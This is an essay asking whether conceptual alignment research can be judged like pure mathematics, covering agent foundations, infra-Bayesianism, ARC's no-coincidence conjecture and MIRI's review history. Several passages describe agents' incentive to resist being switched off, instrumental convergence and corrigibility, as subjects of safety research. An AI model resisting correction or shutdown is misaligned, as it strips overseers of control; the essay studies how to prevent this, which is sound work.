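# Can Conceptual Alignment Research Be Judged Like Pure Mathematics?

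## What conceptual alignment research is, and how mathematicians reach verdicts

AI alignment is the problem of building AI systems that do what people intend, including systems far more capable than the people who oversee them. Most researchers in the field run experiments in which they train a model, test it and adjust the training. A much smaller number do conceptual alignment research, which relies mainly on definitions, arguments and theorems. Its best-known branch is agent foundations, the mathematical and philosophical study of what agents are and how idealized agents reason, make decisions and trust their successors. An agent is, roughly, anything that chooses actions to bring about what it wants.

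Many agent foundations papers contain definitions, lemmas and proofs, like mathematics papers. Mathematicians have a good record of agreeing on which proofs are correct. Whether their way of judging work also suits alignment research depends on what they judge and on what alignment researchers want from their theorems.

### Three terms, with a question for each

One question about generalization in the wider field of alignment is whether a system that behaves well in training and in tests, where its developers control the conditions, will keep behaving well in long, large-scale tasks in the world, where they don't. Resolution, a nonprofit research organization that launched in 2026, puts this question at the centre of its program. Experiments can partly address it, since developers can hold back some test conditions and see whether good behaviour carries over to them.

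Experiments are less useful for other questions. Suppose an AI has to decide whether to cooperate with a near copy of itself, and neither can see what the other does. The copy will probably reason the same way. Should the AI count its own choice as evidence about the copy's choice, or should it ignore the connection because it cannot cause the copy to do anything? This is a question for conceptual alignment research, because observation won't show which answer is rational, and nobody can prove an answer without first settling on a definition of rational choice.

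In *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith distinguishes conceptual alignment research from other work by how people can check it. Some tasks have a score that makes progress easy to see. Much alignment research resembles ordinary science, and Carlsmith is fairly optimistic about evaluating it because people have evaluated ordinary science well enough so far. Conceptual alignment research is the rest, which neither empirical feedback nor formal methods can readily evaluate. People have to judge it by thinking it over, which Carlsmith considers a comparatively weak method. The category includes more than philosophy, as Carlsmith notes in *Building AIs that do human-like philosophy*.

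The name is older than this definition. *Alignment Research = Conceptual Alignment Research + Applied Alignment Research* (adamShimi, 2021) already used it for one of the field's two parts. Other researchers use different terms for similar work. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis and colleagues, 2026) describes "fuzzy tasks" that are hard to supervise. *Introducing the Conceptual Reasoning Index* (Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2026) discusses conceptual reasoning, where evidence is limited, nobody can in practice verify the answer, and people must rely mostly on argument. The team, from the nonprofit Redwood Research and the AI company Anthropic, built a test of this ability for AI models. Its decision theory part shows that one subject can contain both checkable and uncheckable questions. It has 407 questions with right answers, about agents that face near copies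 of themselves or accurate predictions of their own behaviour. Another 130 questions record only a model's attitudes, and the team leaves those out of the score.

Agent foundations has the same mixed character. In its *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025*, Arb Research describes the field's aim as philosophical clarity and mathematical formalizations of building blocks such as agency, optimization and abstraction. Researchers hope that a rigorous understanding of agents will yield impossibility results and conditions that any safe design must meet, and that engineers can eventually design to them. One question in the field, from Alex Altair's *Agent foundations: not really math, not really science* (2025), is what fraction of AI systems will show instrumental convergence, the tendency of agents with quite different final goals to seek the same useful means, such as resources or protection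 from being switched off.

Once a researcher has defined "agent" and "seek", other people can check a proof about that fraction as strictly as anything else, but they cannot check the definitions that way. So, more exactly, conceptual alignment research is AI safety work that neither experiments alone nor proofs alone can check, because it depends on choosing the right concepts and arguments.

### The groups at work in 2026

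The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit, began the agent foundations program, and much of that tradition now continues at Resolution. Researchers from the alignment team of the UK government's AI Security Institute and from Timaeus, an alignment theory group, founded Resolution under the name Sequent. Clark (2026) reported the launch in mid-June in *Import AI 461*. Resolution wants 40 to 80 staff within two years. Much of its funding will come from Coefficient Giving, according to Resolution's *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving*. The same funder, then called Open Philanthropy, commissioned a 2016 expert review of MIRI's papers.

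The initial members of Resolution's agent foundations team are Jeremy Gillen, Abram Demski, Sam Eisenstat, Scott Garrabrant and Kaarel Hänni. In *Resolution has a new Agent Foundations team*, Gillen describes it as in the spirit of MIRI's agent foundations team and lists three current projects: what concepts are, trust and legitimacy, and better foundations for game theory.

The other groups are small too. The Alignment Research Center (ARC) tries to formalize explanations of what a neural network does precisely enough to predict when a new input will cause extreme behaviour. Vanessa Kosoy leads the learning-theoretic agenda, which seeks a mathematical theory of agents that covers both humans and AIs. Altair's group, Dovetail, runs a fellowship in agent foundations. LessWrong's *Agent Foundations* index also lists the July 2026 announcement of AIXI Labs, which shares its name with a mathematical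 model of an agent with unlimited computing power. At the end of 2025, Arb Research estimated that Kosoy's agenda had three full-time people and ARC's line of work had no more than ten. It roughly estimated that over 500 people, mostly inside AI companies, worked on adjusting models' behaviour directly.

### Four things that let mathematicians judge

In *On proof and progress in mathematics* (1994), William Thurston, one of the leading geometers of the twentieth century, described how mathematicians come to accept each other's work. Parts of the following list draw on his essay.

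- Mathematicians share a standard of proof. A proof has to lead from definitions and known results to its conclusion by steps that a trained reader cannot reasonably refuse. Euclid's argument that the primes never run out is an example: multiply together all the primes on any finite list, add one, and the result has a prime factor that the list lacks.
- They have target problems, stated open problems whose solution the community would recognize and count as progress. One was the Poincaré conjecture, that every closed three-dimensional space in which all loops can shrink to a point is a sphere as far as topology is concerned. After nearly a century of attempts, as *Rereading Thurston* (2017) recounts, Grigori Perelman presented a proof in three papers in 2002 and 2003, and later declined the million-dollar prize for it.
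- They have barrier results, proofs that a whole class of methods cannot solve a given problem. Gödel's incompleteness theorem is the most famous result of roughly this kind: in Thurston's summary, no consistent formal system can be powerful enough to serve as a basis for all of mathematics, so nobody need go on looking for one.
- They have specialists who check new work and accept or reject it. When Andrew Wiles announced a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 1993, experts soon judged it basically correct on the strength of its main ideas. Detailed checking then exposed a gap, which Wiles and Richard Taylor closed the following year.

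The standard of proof is less mechanical than it may look from outside. As a graduate student at Berkeley, Thurston found that specialists relied on some facts that no one had written down, and that they knew some published theorems to be false. He thought mathematics is reliable mostly because people are good at spotting where an argument might be weak, even though they are rather poor at checking formal correctness.

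Thurston's own work is an example. He conjectured that every three-dimensional space has a certain kind of geometric structure, and proved this for a large class called Haken manifolds. Other mathematicians soon began citing the theorem, partly because they trusted him and the experts he had discussed it with. By 1994 he considered the published record good enough to rely on, but *Mathematical Illustration* (2026) still states that the proof was never fully published.

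In 1994 Thurston also thought fully formal proofs were out of reach for the time being, but they are now possible in Lean, a programming language for writing proofs. A computer checks each step, so readers don't have to trust whoever wrote the proof. A successful check establishes that the conclusion follows from the premises as someone typed them in, but not that the result is important.

### "Is it correct?" and "does it matter?"

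A theorem is correct if its conclusion follows from its definitions and assumptions. Its importance depends on whether those definitions describe something worth understanding and whether the result lets people think or do something new.

Answering one of these questions does not answer the other. Thurston mentions a beginner who gets a computer to print the first 10,000 primes, then finds that the printout is accurate but isn't what they wanted. A statement can also matter a great deal while nobody knows whether it is true, as the Poincaré conjecture did for most of a century.

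A sound proof stays sound, but a theorem can become less important without anyone finding an error, because importance comes in degrees and varies with a reader's purposes. Thurston expected this to happen to his theorem on Haken manifolds. He thought it would have little logical use once someone proved the general conjecture, although it had helped to persuade people of the larger picture. Perelman's papers later proved the general conjecture.

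Mathematicians judge importance partly by taste, by what strikes them as deep or beautiful. Thurston measured success by whether the work "enables people to understand and think more clearly and effectively about mathematics". His example was the four-colour theorem, that four colours are enough to colour any map so that neighbouring regions differ. Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved it with a massive computer calculation, and the proof caused an argument. In Thurston's view, hardly anyone doubted the theorem, but people were unhappy because the proof did not help them understand why it was true.

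Thurston had a stake in the debate. Arthur Jaffe and Frank Quinn had published an article in 1993 that criticized speculative mathematics and used his geometric conjecture as an example, and *Mathematical Illustration* presents his essay as a defence of his own work. Jaffe and Quinn replied in their *Response to comments on "Theoretical mathematics"* (1994) that a mathematician of such unusual power should be careful about extrapolating from his own experience to other people's needs. Gila Hanna and Brendan Larvor caution more broadly in *As Thurston Says* (2020) that a quotation from one mathematician, however eminent, cannot represent the profession, because surveys show that mathematicians' opinions about their own practice are diverse and unstable. The quarrel did not change the standard of proof, which Thurston explicitly declined to weaken. He wanted mathematicians to give credit for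 explanations and ways of thinking as well as finished theorems.

In alignment, the second question has an extra part. Suppose somebody proves that agents of a certain kind are corrigible, meaning that they don't resist when their overseers correct them or shut them down. A referee can confirm that the conclusion follows from the formal definitions of "agent" and "resistance". Even if the proof is correct, whether the theorem matters for safety depends on whether the formal definition of resistance covers the behaviour that people worry about, and on whether anyone will build AI systems of that kind. The formalization gap is the distance between a theorem's definitions and the informal concepts they should capture. Alignment researchers, unlike pure mathematicians, need their definitions to match something outside mathematics.

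### Neither quite mathematics nor quite science

In an August 2025 essay, Altair tries to say what sort of work this leaves. The essay contrasts the classical pictures of science and mathematics. In the first, a researcher observes a phenomenon and looks for a theory, preferably a simple one, whose outputs match the observations. The theory earns its standing by correctly predicting new observations. In the second, a mathematician uses rules of inference to derive theorems from axioms. Neither the axioms nor the theorems have to reflect anything real, and opinions about which theorems are important rest partly on aesthetics.

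Altair claims that agent foundations is not really either of these, because it studies a real-world phenomenon, agents, with methods that are almost entirely mathematical or philosophical. Altair holds that agency does not depend on what the agent is made of, and sees no use for experiments in studying it. But researchers are not sure which mathematical objects describe agency, and they spend much of their effort trying to find out. Altair also argues that AI reverses the usual order of science. Physicists see a phenomenon and look for the laws behind it, whereas people already know the laws of AI, namely the mathematics of computation and the learning algorithms, and want to know what phenomena will follow. What people already know determines the answers, much as axioms determine whether a conjecture is true. Altair offers this as one researcher's view, but has the impression that it holds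 for the whole field.

Thurston called the picture of mathematicians deducing theorems from given axioms a caricature because it leaves out where the questions come from. The founders of Resolution suggest that choosing good definitions may be the hardest part of mathematics. If they are right, searching for the right mathematical objects does not by itself distinguish agent foundations from mathematics. Nguyen, in *The Role of Rigor in Artificial Intelligence*, gives this kind of work its own standard, conceptual rigor, which covers clear terms and explicit starting assumptions. Nguyen expects this standard to make disagreements more precise but not to end them.

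The field differs from mathematics in the test its definitions eventually have to pass. Mathematicians can justify a definition by the theory they develop from it. Altair's definitions have to fit AI agents more powerful than any that exist, and nobody can check whether they do until somebody builds such an agent.

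## The case for judging alignment theory by its theorems

Before anyone builds very powerful AI agents, researchers can decide what a good theory of them would have to prove. Two programs work this way, and both give outsiders something definite to check. Vanessa Kosoy's learning-theoretic agenda aims for mathematical guarantees about how well an agent learns. The Alignment Research Center (ARC) has published a conjecture in complexity theory, the study of how much computation a problem requires, and has said it may change direction if the conjecture is false.

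### Guarantees for a learning agent

Kosoy's *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* (2023) compares the role of theory in alignment with its role in cryptography. Once a cryptographer has proved a protocol secure in a mathematical model, anyone relying on it can concentrate on whether the model's assumptions hold, such as the assumption that users don't pick their birthdays as passwords. Kosoy wants models in which researchers can prove that a particular AI design is aligned, or at least state well-supported conjectures about it. They would still have to verify the assumptions in the actual system, but Kosoy thinks this is much better than relying on a series of informal steps, any of which may be wrong or hide an assumption.

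The agenda starts from AIXI, Marcus Hutter's model of an ideal agent. AIXI considers every environment that a computer program could produce, gives simpler programs more weight, updates on its observations and picks the actions with the highest expected reward. By definition it does as well as possible on average over all those environments. But a good average does not guarantee good performance in the one universe people live in. Kosoy therefore asks for what statisticians call a frequentist guarantee, which requires the agent's behaviour to approach the best possible in every environment of a stated class.

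The usual measure is regret, an agent's expected loss under its own policy minus its expected loss under the best policy for its environment. David Matolcsi's *Performance guarantees in classical learning theory and infra-Bayesianism* (2023) sets out the standard definition of success. Suppose the agent discounts the future by a factor γ each turn, so a γ close to 1 gives it a long effective lifespan. A class of environments is learnable if there is a family of policies, one for each γ, whose regret goes to zero in every environment of the class as γ approaches 1, which means an agent that lives long enough can explore and still have little regret.

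Some classes fail this test. For example, a class might contain one environment where opening with move A leads to permanent reward and move B to permanent loss, and another where the reverse is true. No policy does well in both. Kosoy calls such irreversible moves traps, and shows that learning can still be hard without them. If an agent earns a reward only by typing an n-bit password, it will need on the order of 2ⁿ attempts, about a trillion for 40 bits, even if it can retry as often as it likes. Yet the environment with a 40-bit password takes little more than 40 bits to describe. So no agent can be guaranteed to learn every simple environment quickly, even without traps.

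### When no hypothesis is exactly right

Kosoy also expects that the true environment will often lie outside the agent's class, which learning theorists call nonrealizability. An agent can't hold a full model of a world larger than itself, and two agents that tried to simulate each other exactly would never finish. Brittany Gelb's *What is Inadequate about Bayesianism for AI Alignment* (2025) explains that an agent can't even start by counting every environment as possible.

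Matolcsi gives a small example of what can go wrong. An agent chooses each turn between X, which incurs no loss, and Y, which incurs a loss of 1. All its hypotheses are bandits, environments in which each outcome depends only on the action just taken. One policy is to play Y as long as the observations alternate 0, 1, 0, 1, and to play X forever once the pattern breaks. In any bandit the pattern almost certainly breaks soon, so this foolish policy has very low regret and passes the test. But if the observations really do keep alternating, the agent plays Y forever.

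Kosoy and a collaborator who writes as Diffractor proposed a remedy in *Introduction To The Infra-Bayesianism Sequence* (2020). In the AXRP podcast episode *Infra-Bayesian Physicalism with Vanessa Kosoy* (2022), Kosoy says that they borrowed its main idea from imprecise probability, a theory that mostly decision theorists and economists had used. Whereas an ordinary hypothesis gives one probability distribution over what happens next, an infra-Bayesian hypothesis, or law, gives a set of distributions and leaves open which applies. For instance, a law might specify that a lever pays out with a probability between 20% and 40%, and place no limits on anything else.

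The set must be closed and convex, meaning it includes its boundary and every mixture of its members. The agent judges each policy by the worst result the law allows, as if a malicious opponent picked a distribution from the set each turn. Kosoy's circle calls this opponent Murphy. *On the Computational Tractability of Robust Bandits* (2026) notes that this worst-case rule follows from natural axioms about preferences. Regret is now the policy's worst-case loss minus the smallest worst-case loss any policy could achieve.

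A law has the advantage that it can be right about only part of the world. Matolcsi considers a sequence with a 1 at every square-free position (one whose number no square larger than 1 divides) and a 0 elsewhere, where the agent loses something at each 1. Ordinary hypotheses with finitely many states give this sequence almost no chance of appearing, so a classical agent can pass every test and still play Y whenever it sees it. But a simple law describes much of the sequence: every fourth and every ninth symbol is 0, and the rest are unconstrained. Under that law Murphy could put a 1 at about 67% of positions, whereas the square-free sequence has 1s at about 61%. Murphy would accept fewer 1s in exchange for making the agent lose on every turn. A policy with this flaw therefore has high regret under the law, so an agent that has learned the law can't have it, even though none of the agent's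 hypotheses fully describes the sequence.

### What the papers of 2025 and 2026 prove

By early 2023 there were proofs that infra-Bayesian agents can learn classes of bandits and finite-state worlds in which the agent can always get from any state to any other. Those theorems show that regret eventually vanishes. *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making* (2025), with Diffractor as first author, bounds how large regret can be when each model attaches a convex set of distributions to each decision. In one family of examples, a hypothesis assigns one recommended action to each state and step. Under that hypothesis, if the agent takes the recommended action, the reward plus a score for the next state will average at least some constant, while other actions can have any result. In a separate paper, Kosoy studies learners that may give several labels at once.

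*On the Computational Tractability of Robust Bandits* (October 2026) examines how much computation it takes to solve robust bandit problems. Its learner has to discover the set of distributions, which related research assumes the learner already knows. But its target is easier, because the learner is measured against the worst-case value of the true hypothesis rather than the best choice in hindsight. *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (2026) compares infra-Bayesian agents with standard reinforcement learning methods on worst-case robustness.

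Three further papers from 2026 bear on another defect of AIXI, that no computer can run it. In 2023 Kosoy complained that the known tractable substitutes usually lack any form of Occam's razor, the preference for simpler hypotheses. Kosoy (2026), in *Stringological sequence prediction I*, gives algorithms that predict the next symbol of a sequence with modest time and memory, and bounds their mistakes by how complex the sequence is. ("Stringology" is the study of algorithms on strings of symbols.)

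The paper measures a sequence's complexity in two ways. The first is the size of the smallest straight-line program for the sequence, a list of instructions that each write one symbol or join two earlier strings. Twenty-three instructions can write more than two million symbols of 0101..., because each join can double the length. The second is the number of states in the smallest automaton, a machine with a fixed number of internal states, that can compute any symbol from the digits of its position. *Stringological sequence prediction II* (2026) considers automata that read those digits from right to left. *Stringological sequence prediction III* (2026) examines a tradeoff between how efficient a predictor is and how rich a range of sequences it can handle.

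These are ordinary theorems about learning, and a specialist who knows nothing about alignment could referee them. But the predictors take no actions and have no goals, so the series is still far from a theory of agents.

### A conjecture about coincidences

ARC's problem comes from the mathematician Timothy Gowers, who asked why mathematicians often believe statements that nobody has proved, such as that every digit is equally common in π. His no-coincidence principle is that if an apparently outrageous coincidence happens in mathematics, there is a reason for it. If 3 made up 11% of the digits of π, somebody should be able to explain why, perhaps without a full proof. ARC's *A computational no-coincidence principle* (2025) turns this into a formal statement about circuits.

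The circuits take a string of 3n bits and return another string of 3n bits. They are reversible, which means that every gate is a one-to-one function and different inputs always give different outputs. Call a circuit zero-avoiding if no input that ends in n zeros produces an output that also ends in n zeros. (ARC calls this property P.)

A circuit that scrambled its inputs like a random permutation would almost never be zero-avoiding. There are 2²ⁿ inputs that end in n zeros, and each has a chance of about 2⁻ⁿ of producing an output that also ends in n zeros, so the chance that none does is roughly e^(−2ⁿ). With n = 10, about a million inputs would all have to avoid a 1 in 1,024 chance, and the odds against that are more than 10⁴⁴⁴ to 1. Zero-avoiding circuits do exist, but there seems to be a reason whenever one does. For example, a circuit that flips every bit is zero-avoiding because it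 turns the final zeros into ones.

The conjecture is that there exists a verification algorithm V, which runs in polynomial time (its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the input's size), takes a reversible circuit and an advice string, and meets two conditions:

- For every zero-avoiding circuit, there is an advice string of length polynomial in the circuit's size that makes V accept.
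- For 99% of random reversible circuits, no such advice string exists.

"There exists" comes first, so a single V has to work for all circuits. The first condition allows no exceptions, but it requires only that suitable short advice exists, not that anyone can find it. The second condition lets V accept some circuits that aren't zero-avoiding, as long as they are rare. ARC shows that V must sometimes do this. A circuit that leaves its first n bits alone and scrambles the other 2n has about a 1 in 2.7 chance of being zero-avoiding. Pointing out the untouched bits therefore has to be enough to make V accept, so V will also accept circuits of this kind that aren't zero-avoiding. ARC suggests defining a "random" circuit as n² layers of gates, with each gate drawn from the 40,320 one-to-one functions on three bits.

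The 99% also makes the conjecture much weaker than one requiring V to reject every circuit that isn't zero-avoiding. That stronger version would be equivalent to NP = coNP, which most complexity theorists doubt. NP is the class of problems whose "yes" answers have short proofs that a computer can check quickly, and coNP is the corresponding class for "no" answers.

Proving the conjecture would require producing a V and showing that it meets both conditions. ARC suspects that this is impossible even if the conjecture is true, because nobody could rule out that some circuit is zero-avoiding by luck. The conjecture would then be independent of the standard axioms of mathematics. ARC still thinks researchers could realistically find a particular V that probably works. Refuting the conjecture would require showing that every polynomial-time V breaks one of the conditions. If NP = coNP, the conjecture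 is true (assuming, as ARC does, that hardly any random circuits are zero-avoiding). A refutation would therefore also prove that NP and coNP differ, and so that P and NP differ, a question that complexity theorists have worked on for half a century. A refutation that relies on a standard cryptographic assumption would be a more realistic aim.

ARC also worries that the conjecture could be true for a trivial reason. The conjecture's first version concerned circuits that always output 1, and a verifier could pass by running the circuit on a few random inputs. ARC dropped that version and says it would revise the current one if someone found a similar trick. That is reasonable, but it means that solving the stated problem might not count as solving the one ARC has in mind.

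### Why circuits might matter for AI

A trained neural network makes far smaller errors on its training data than a random network would. ARC thinks this surprising fact should also have an explanation in the network's internal structure. People wouldn't need to understand the explanation, because ARC wants to feed it to algorithms that estimate the risk of rare disasters or detect when a network produces a good-looking output by an unusual mechanism. Some researchers share the intuition that such explanations always exist, and others don't. ARC found such an informal claim hard to argue about, and made the conjecture partly to state the belief precisely enough that it could be shown wrong. The conjecture is about circuits, though, and extends to trained networks only by analogy.

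The conjecture still appears to be open in 2026. *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, a later account by one ARC staff member, keeps the no-coincidence principle as a premise but says that ARC does not fully understand even one non-trivial case of finding structure and using it. Its author would see continued failure on toy examples as a serious warning sign.

More of the recent progress concerns the Matching Sampling Principle. According to the principle, every network architecture has a method for estimating a network's behaviour from its weights that is at least as accurate, on average over random networks, as sampling (running the network on random inputs). ARC has such a method for multilayer perceptrons, a simple kind of neural network, and it is more efficient than sampling.

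### What a precise statement makes possible

Nate Soares of MIRI has argued that alignment researchers don't "stack", meaning that adding people to a program helps little. Kosoy replies that the learning-theoretic agenda has many "shovel-ready" problems that people can work on in parallel, and in 2023 pointed newcomers to a prize for work on them. ARC also hopes to divide its estimation problems among academics who each know a particular kind of function well.

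At least one outsider has already built on ARC's conjecture. In *Amplifying the Computational No-Coincidence Conjecture*, Glauber De Bona, an independent researcher, proved that with one plausible extra assumption the conjecture implies an arbitrarily stronger version of itself. Neither producing nor checking this proof requires sharing ARC's views about neural networks.

Infra-Bayesianism has been harder for newcomers to learn. Kosoy once told Matolcsi that only three people fully understood the original sequence of posts, and its authors now advise beginners to start elsewhere because its notation is obsolete. Gelb and others have since written gentler introductions. A precise statement lets outsiders contribute only if they can learn its mathematical language in a reasonable time.

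Results in both programs can also build on earlier work. A classical theorem states that a countable class is learnable if all its finite subsets are. Matolcsi points out that it holds for infra-Bayesian laws with exactly the same proof. The second and third stringology papers reuse the definitions of the first.

ARC's own agenda provides some evidence that precision is valuable. The Matching Sampling Principle has a formal statement, and work on it has produced algorithms. Mechanistic anomaly detection aims to spot outputs that look good for the wrong reasons. According to ARC, nobody has turned it into a well-defined conjecture, and it is mostly on hold. The comparison is limited, because the problems that people manage to formalize may simply be the easier ones.

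Kosoy proposes to judge a theory by more than its theorems. *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* recommends starting from plausible assumptions, building a theory and then asking whether it is rich, connects with other knowledge, explains things and proves useful. Each counts as evidence that the theory is on the right track.

### A critic who checked the mathematics

Matolcsi, who trained in pure mathematics, spent about three months studying infra-Bayesianism under Kosoy's mentorship and in February 2023 published a technical assessment and a mostly critical general review. In the review, Matolcsi reported many definitions and conjectures but very few useful properties that had been proved for infra-Bayesian agents but not for AIXI. Matolcsi also called the output fairly impressive for two people working on hard problems for a few years, and praised how the theory handles dilemmas in which somebody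 predicts the agent's choice.

The technical assessment called the current guarantees "pretty weak", though better than the classical ones. Its main example is an agent that has learned that a hot stove always burns its hand, and that prepares for the worst its laws allow. If the weather then improves and the agent finds a coin in its pocket, its situation may be better than the worst case under every one of its laws. From then on, the guarantee no longer rules out touching the stove.

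Kosoy agreed that low regret doesn't rule out touching the stove, but replied that a natural algorithm, which picks a plausible hypothesis and follows the best policy for it, would do so only if some plausible hypothesis favoured it. Kosoy also proposed a stricter requirement to exclude such behaviour, but withdrew it after finding that two laws can both be true while no single policy is optimal for both. Neither had to defer to the other's reputation to settle the point.

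A second, more damaging criticism concerned infra-Bayesian physicalism, an extension of the theory. Its agent cares about which computations the universe runs but, under the theory's mathematics, can't give any of them a negative value. Matolcsi concluded that such an agent would let people suffer for eons in exchange for an ice cream, and considered the framework a failure for this reason. Kosoy accepted that the problem was serious. The best answer Matolcsi had heard was that in a finite universe, torture would take up room that the agent could use for something good. The flaw later became a research problem, and LessWrong's *Infra-Bayesianism* index lists an April 2025 post by Marcus Ogren on a version of physicalism without this restriction.

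The other main doubt in the review was whether the theory was relevant, which no calculation in the exchange could settle. Matolcsi expected the first dangerous AIs to be messy collections of heuristics, too unlike any ideal agent for the theory to help.

### Deep learning advanced without much theory

In 2023 the researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner objected to theoretical alignment work, arguing that deep learning had advanced by experiment rather than theory. Vanessa Kosoy largely accepts this history. In an interview with Will Petillo, she says that researchers found by trial and error many of the details that make neural networks work, and that nobody has a good theory of why they work.

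She replies that trial and error favours capability over alignment. Evolution, a crude search process, produced the human brain because capability helps agents succeed in the world. No comparable pressure favours human values. Enough experiments could therefore produce very capable systems long before anyone knows how to align them. Kosoy adds that an AI strong enough to defend people against dangerous AIs would have to act in situations far outside its training data, where past tests are a poor guide without a theory of how their results generalise.

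This is a good reason to want a theory but a weaker reason to expect one in time, and Kosoy doesn't claim to know whether the agenda will finish before it is needed. The reply also matters less for failures that developers can find in ordinary testing and correct by experiment.

ARC wants to estimate the probability of a catastrophic behaviour from a network's weights before it happens even once, because the behaviour may be so rare that it never appears in any sample. Researchers can measure progress on simple cases by comparing the estimator's error with that of random sampling when both use the same amount of compute. For multilayer perceptrons, the estimator is often more accurate. ARC lists the extension to transformers, the networks behind today's chatbots, among the problems it could hand to academics.

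## Three other standards: understanding, experiment and philosophical argument

A theorem gives outsiders something definite to check, and Kosoy and ARC both value precise statements partly for that reason. Other people would judge alignment theory differently. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a senior researcher at MIRI, thought in 2016 that a hard proof usually meant MIRI was still confused about a problem. Critics want theorists to test their ideas on humans and existing AI systems. Joe Carlsmith thinks people have to judge much of the work as they judge philosophy, by thinking and arguing about it.

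### Clear ideas and hard proofs

Yudkowsky explained this view in an email before expert reviewers assessed several MIRI papers for Open Philanthropy. Soares (2016) published excerpts from the email in *Comments on the Open Philanthropy Project’s Anonymized Reviews*.

The main example is an off switch. An agent usually achieves less of its goal if somebody switches it off, so it has a reason to stop them. Utility indifference is an attempt to remove that reason. The designer adjusts the agent's utility function, which scores possible outcomes, so that the agent expects to do equally well whether or not anyone presses the switch.

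Yudkowsky and a colleague at MIRI observed that Stuart Armstrong's original proposal for an AI off switch completely failed. Yudkowsky still counted it as a lot of conceptual progress, because anyone who has seen it knows that the off switch is an unsolved problem and that building a powerful AI without solving it would be reckless. The next step would be a solution for agents with unlimited computing power. A version that works with real machine learning techniques would come much later.

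By this standard, a failed proposal can be worth more than a correct theorem. Yudkowsky thought that when MIRI's current solution to a problem looked hard, its researchers were "flailing around" and using complicated results to understand a confusing subject slightly better. He thought a technique that people could adapt for a safe AI would probably have a very simple core, perhaps three paragraphs long, and would seem obvious to a reviewer who hadn't struggled with the problem for years. He compared this to Judea Pearl's work on causation, where the idea of a causal model is simple even though many of the theorems about it are hard to prove.

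There are good reasons to take this view seriously. Engineers will have to apply any theory to systems that differ from the idealized agents in its proofs. A simple idea is more likely to still apply to those systems than a long proof that depends on the details of its assumptions, and Yudkowsky expected the complicated parts of any solution not to carry over to real AIs. Researchers who compete to look impressive also tend to choose problems that allow impressive proofs, whether or not those problems matter. Thurston also valued understanding, but not at the expense of rigorous proof.

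Outsiders will find it hard to tell a simple, important idea from a trivial one. Before the reviews, Soares put a 15% chance on Open Philanthropy's own advisers rating a certain paper as bad progress even on MIRI's terms, and guessed that if they did, they would complain that the mathematics didn't seem hard or that the solution seemed fairly obvious. According to Yudkowsky, people will say the same about the best work in the field. They will also say it about work that really is slight, so a reviewer who finds a paper obvious has learned little about its value.

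Reviewers who read one paper at a time may also miss what its authors find interesting. Two of the papers concerned logical uncertainty, which is uncertainty about statements that logic already settles but that would take too much computation to work out. The first gave a way to assign probabilities that respect known logical relationships, so that the probabilities of claims known to exclude each other never add up to more than 1. The second gave a way to learn from patterns, so that after seeing enough digits of π, for example, a reasoner should think a distant digit is as likely to be a 5 as a 3. Soares agreed with a reviewer that neither result was especially compelling alone. But surprisingly, the simple brute-force methods for reaching the two goals seemed incompatible, and attempts to combine them led to a more general theory.

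That example suggests that it is easier to tell whether researchers have really understood something, or only seem to have, when their claim rules something out. If they claim that two reasonable requirements conflict, other people can try to satisfy both. People can also check that Armstrong's proposal fails without sharing MIRI's opinions about which problems are important.

Another test is whether an idea helps the people who learn it. Yudkowsky expected future graduate students who knew Armstrong's proposal to avoid a mistake that others would make. Someone could show a flawed shutdown plan to people who have read about utility indifference and to people who haven't, and count how many in each group find the flaw. Neither Yudkowsky nor Soares reports such a comparison. A researcher's own sense of being less confused is much weaker evidence, because a mistaken theory can produce it too.

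Researchers choose which problems to pursue partly by mathematical intuition, and Soares found it very hard to explain the reasoning behind these intuitions, even in long conversations with Open Philanthropy's staff. Soares hoped the intuitions would become easier to judge as MIRI built up a record of solving its problems or failing to. Such a record is a sensible way to judge a research program in the long run, but it doesn't help a funder who has to decide before the record exists.

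### Why not run an experiment?

People often ask agent foundations researchers what experiments they plan to do. In *Agent foundations*, Altair considers the question misplaced. Powerful agents don't exist yet, and Altair thinks they would be fatally dangerous by default, so nobody should build one to see what it does. Altair also thinks existing AI models don't show the phenomenon the theory is about.

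Altair also believes that decades of living among agents, together with intensive discussion with other researchers, provide enough information about agency, and that the hard part is understanding it. Chemists, by contrast, needed many measurements, because everyday experience is consistent with many different theories of matter. The essay's examples of what theorists can do include cosmologists, who explained the origin of the universe without being able to intervene in it, and nuclear physicists, who got the first reactions and detonations mostly right on the first try. Both examples are weaker than they look, because cosmologists had telescopes and the nuclear physicists had years of laboratory measurements.

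In the longest reply, an anonymous commenter who doesn't work on AI safety argues that the point of an experiment is to find out whether a mathematical framework describes anything real. For every simplified model that predicts a complex system well, there are vastly more that look similar and fail. Proofs don't help to tell the good models from the bad, because theorems about a badly chosen model can still be valid.

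The commenter accepts that nobody can experiment on a superintelligence, but points out that researchers can study humans, who are at least sometimes agents, and can question current AI models easily and repeatedly. If a theory of agency explains nothing about either, the commenter sees no reason to trust it about the first powerful AIs. The commenter quotes Soares, who expects the first artificial minds to be messy piles of kludges with no clearly separate goal. If humans are too messy for the theory to describe, those AIs may be too.

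The commenter also points out that theorists don't yet know how far the systems they want to align will behave like agents. Humans resemble ideal agents in some respects and not in others. Telling these apart might be the most important thing a theory of agency could do, and the commenter doubts that anyone can do it without new data.

Altair replied that "experiments" had meant things like training neural networks, not every kind of contact with reality. Altair constantly worries about whether the assumptions are realistic when formulating conjectures, and intends to look for concrete ways to apply a theory once it makes strong claims. After a little over three years there was no such theory, and Altair would not have been surprised to need a few more years. So the two agree that a finished theory must be checked against reality, but disagree about how long theorists can reasonably work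 before that happens. Neither proposes a limit.

### What the history of science supports

The anonymous commenter claims that attempts to do difficult science without regular feedback from observation almost always fail. People remember the few pieces of pure mathematics that later proved useful, and forget the rest. Another commenter, aysja, replied in the *Agent foundations* thread with a list of counterexamples:

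- Einstein's thought experiments about simultaneity
- Galileo's concept of instantaneous velocity
- Schrödinger's prediction that the hereditary material would be an aperiodic crystal
- formal logic, from Aristotle to Frege and Boole
- information theory
- Turing machines, which Altair also uses as a model for the field.

According to aysja, most experiments are forgotten too, and ideas of this kind account for so much of scientific progress that even a low success rate could be worth accepting.

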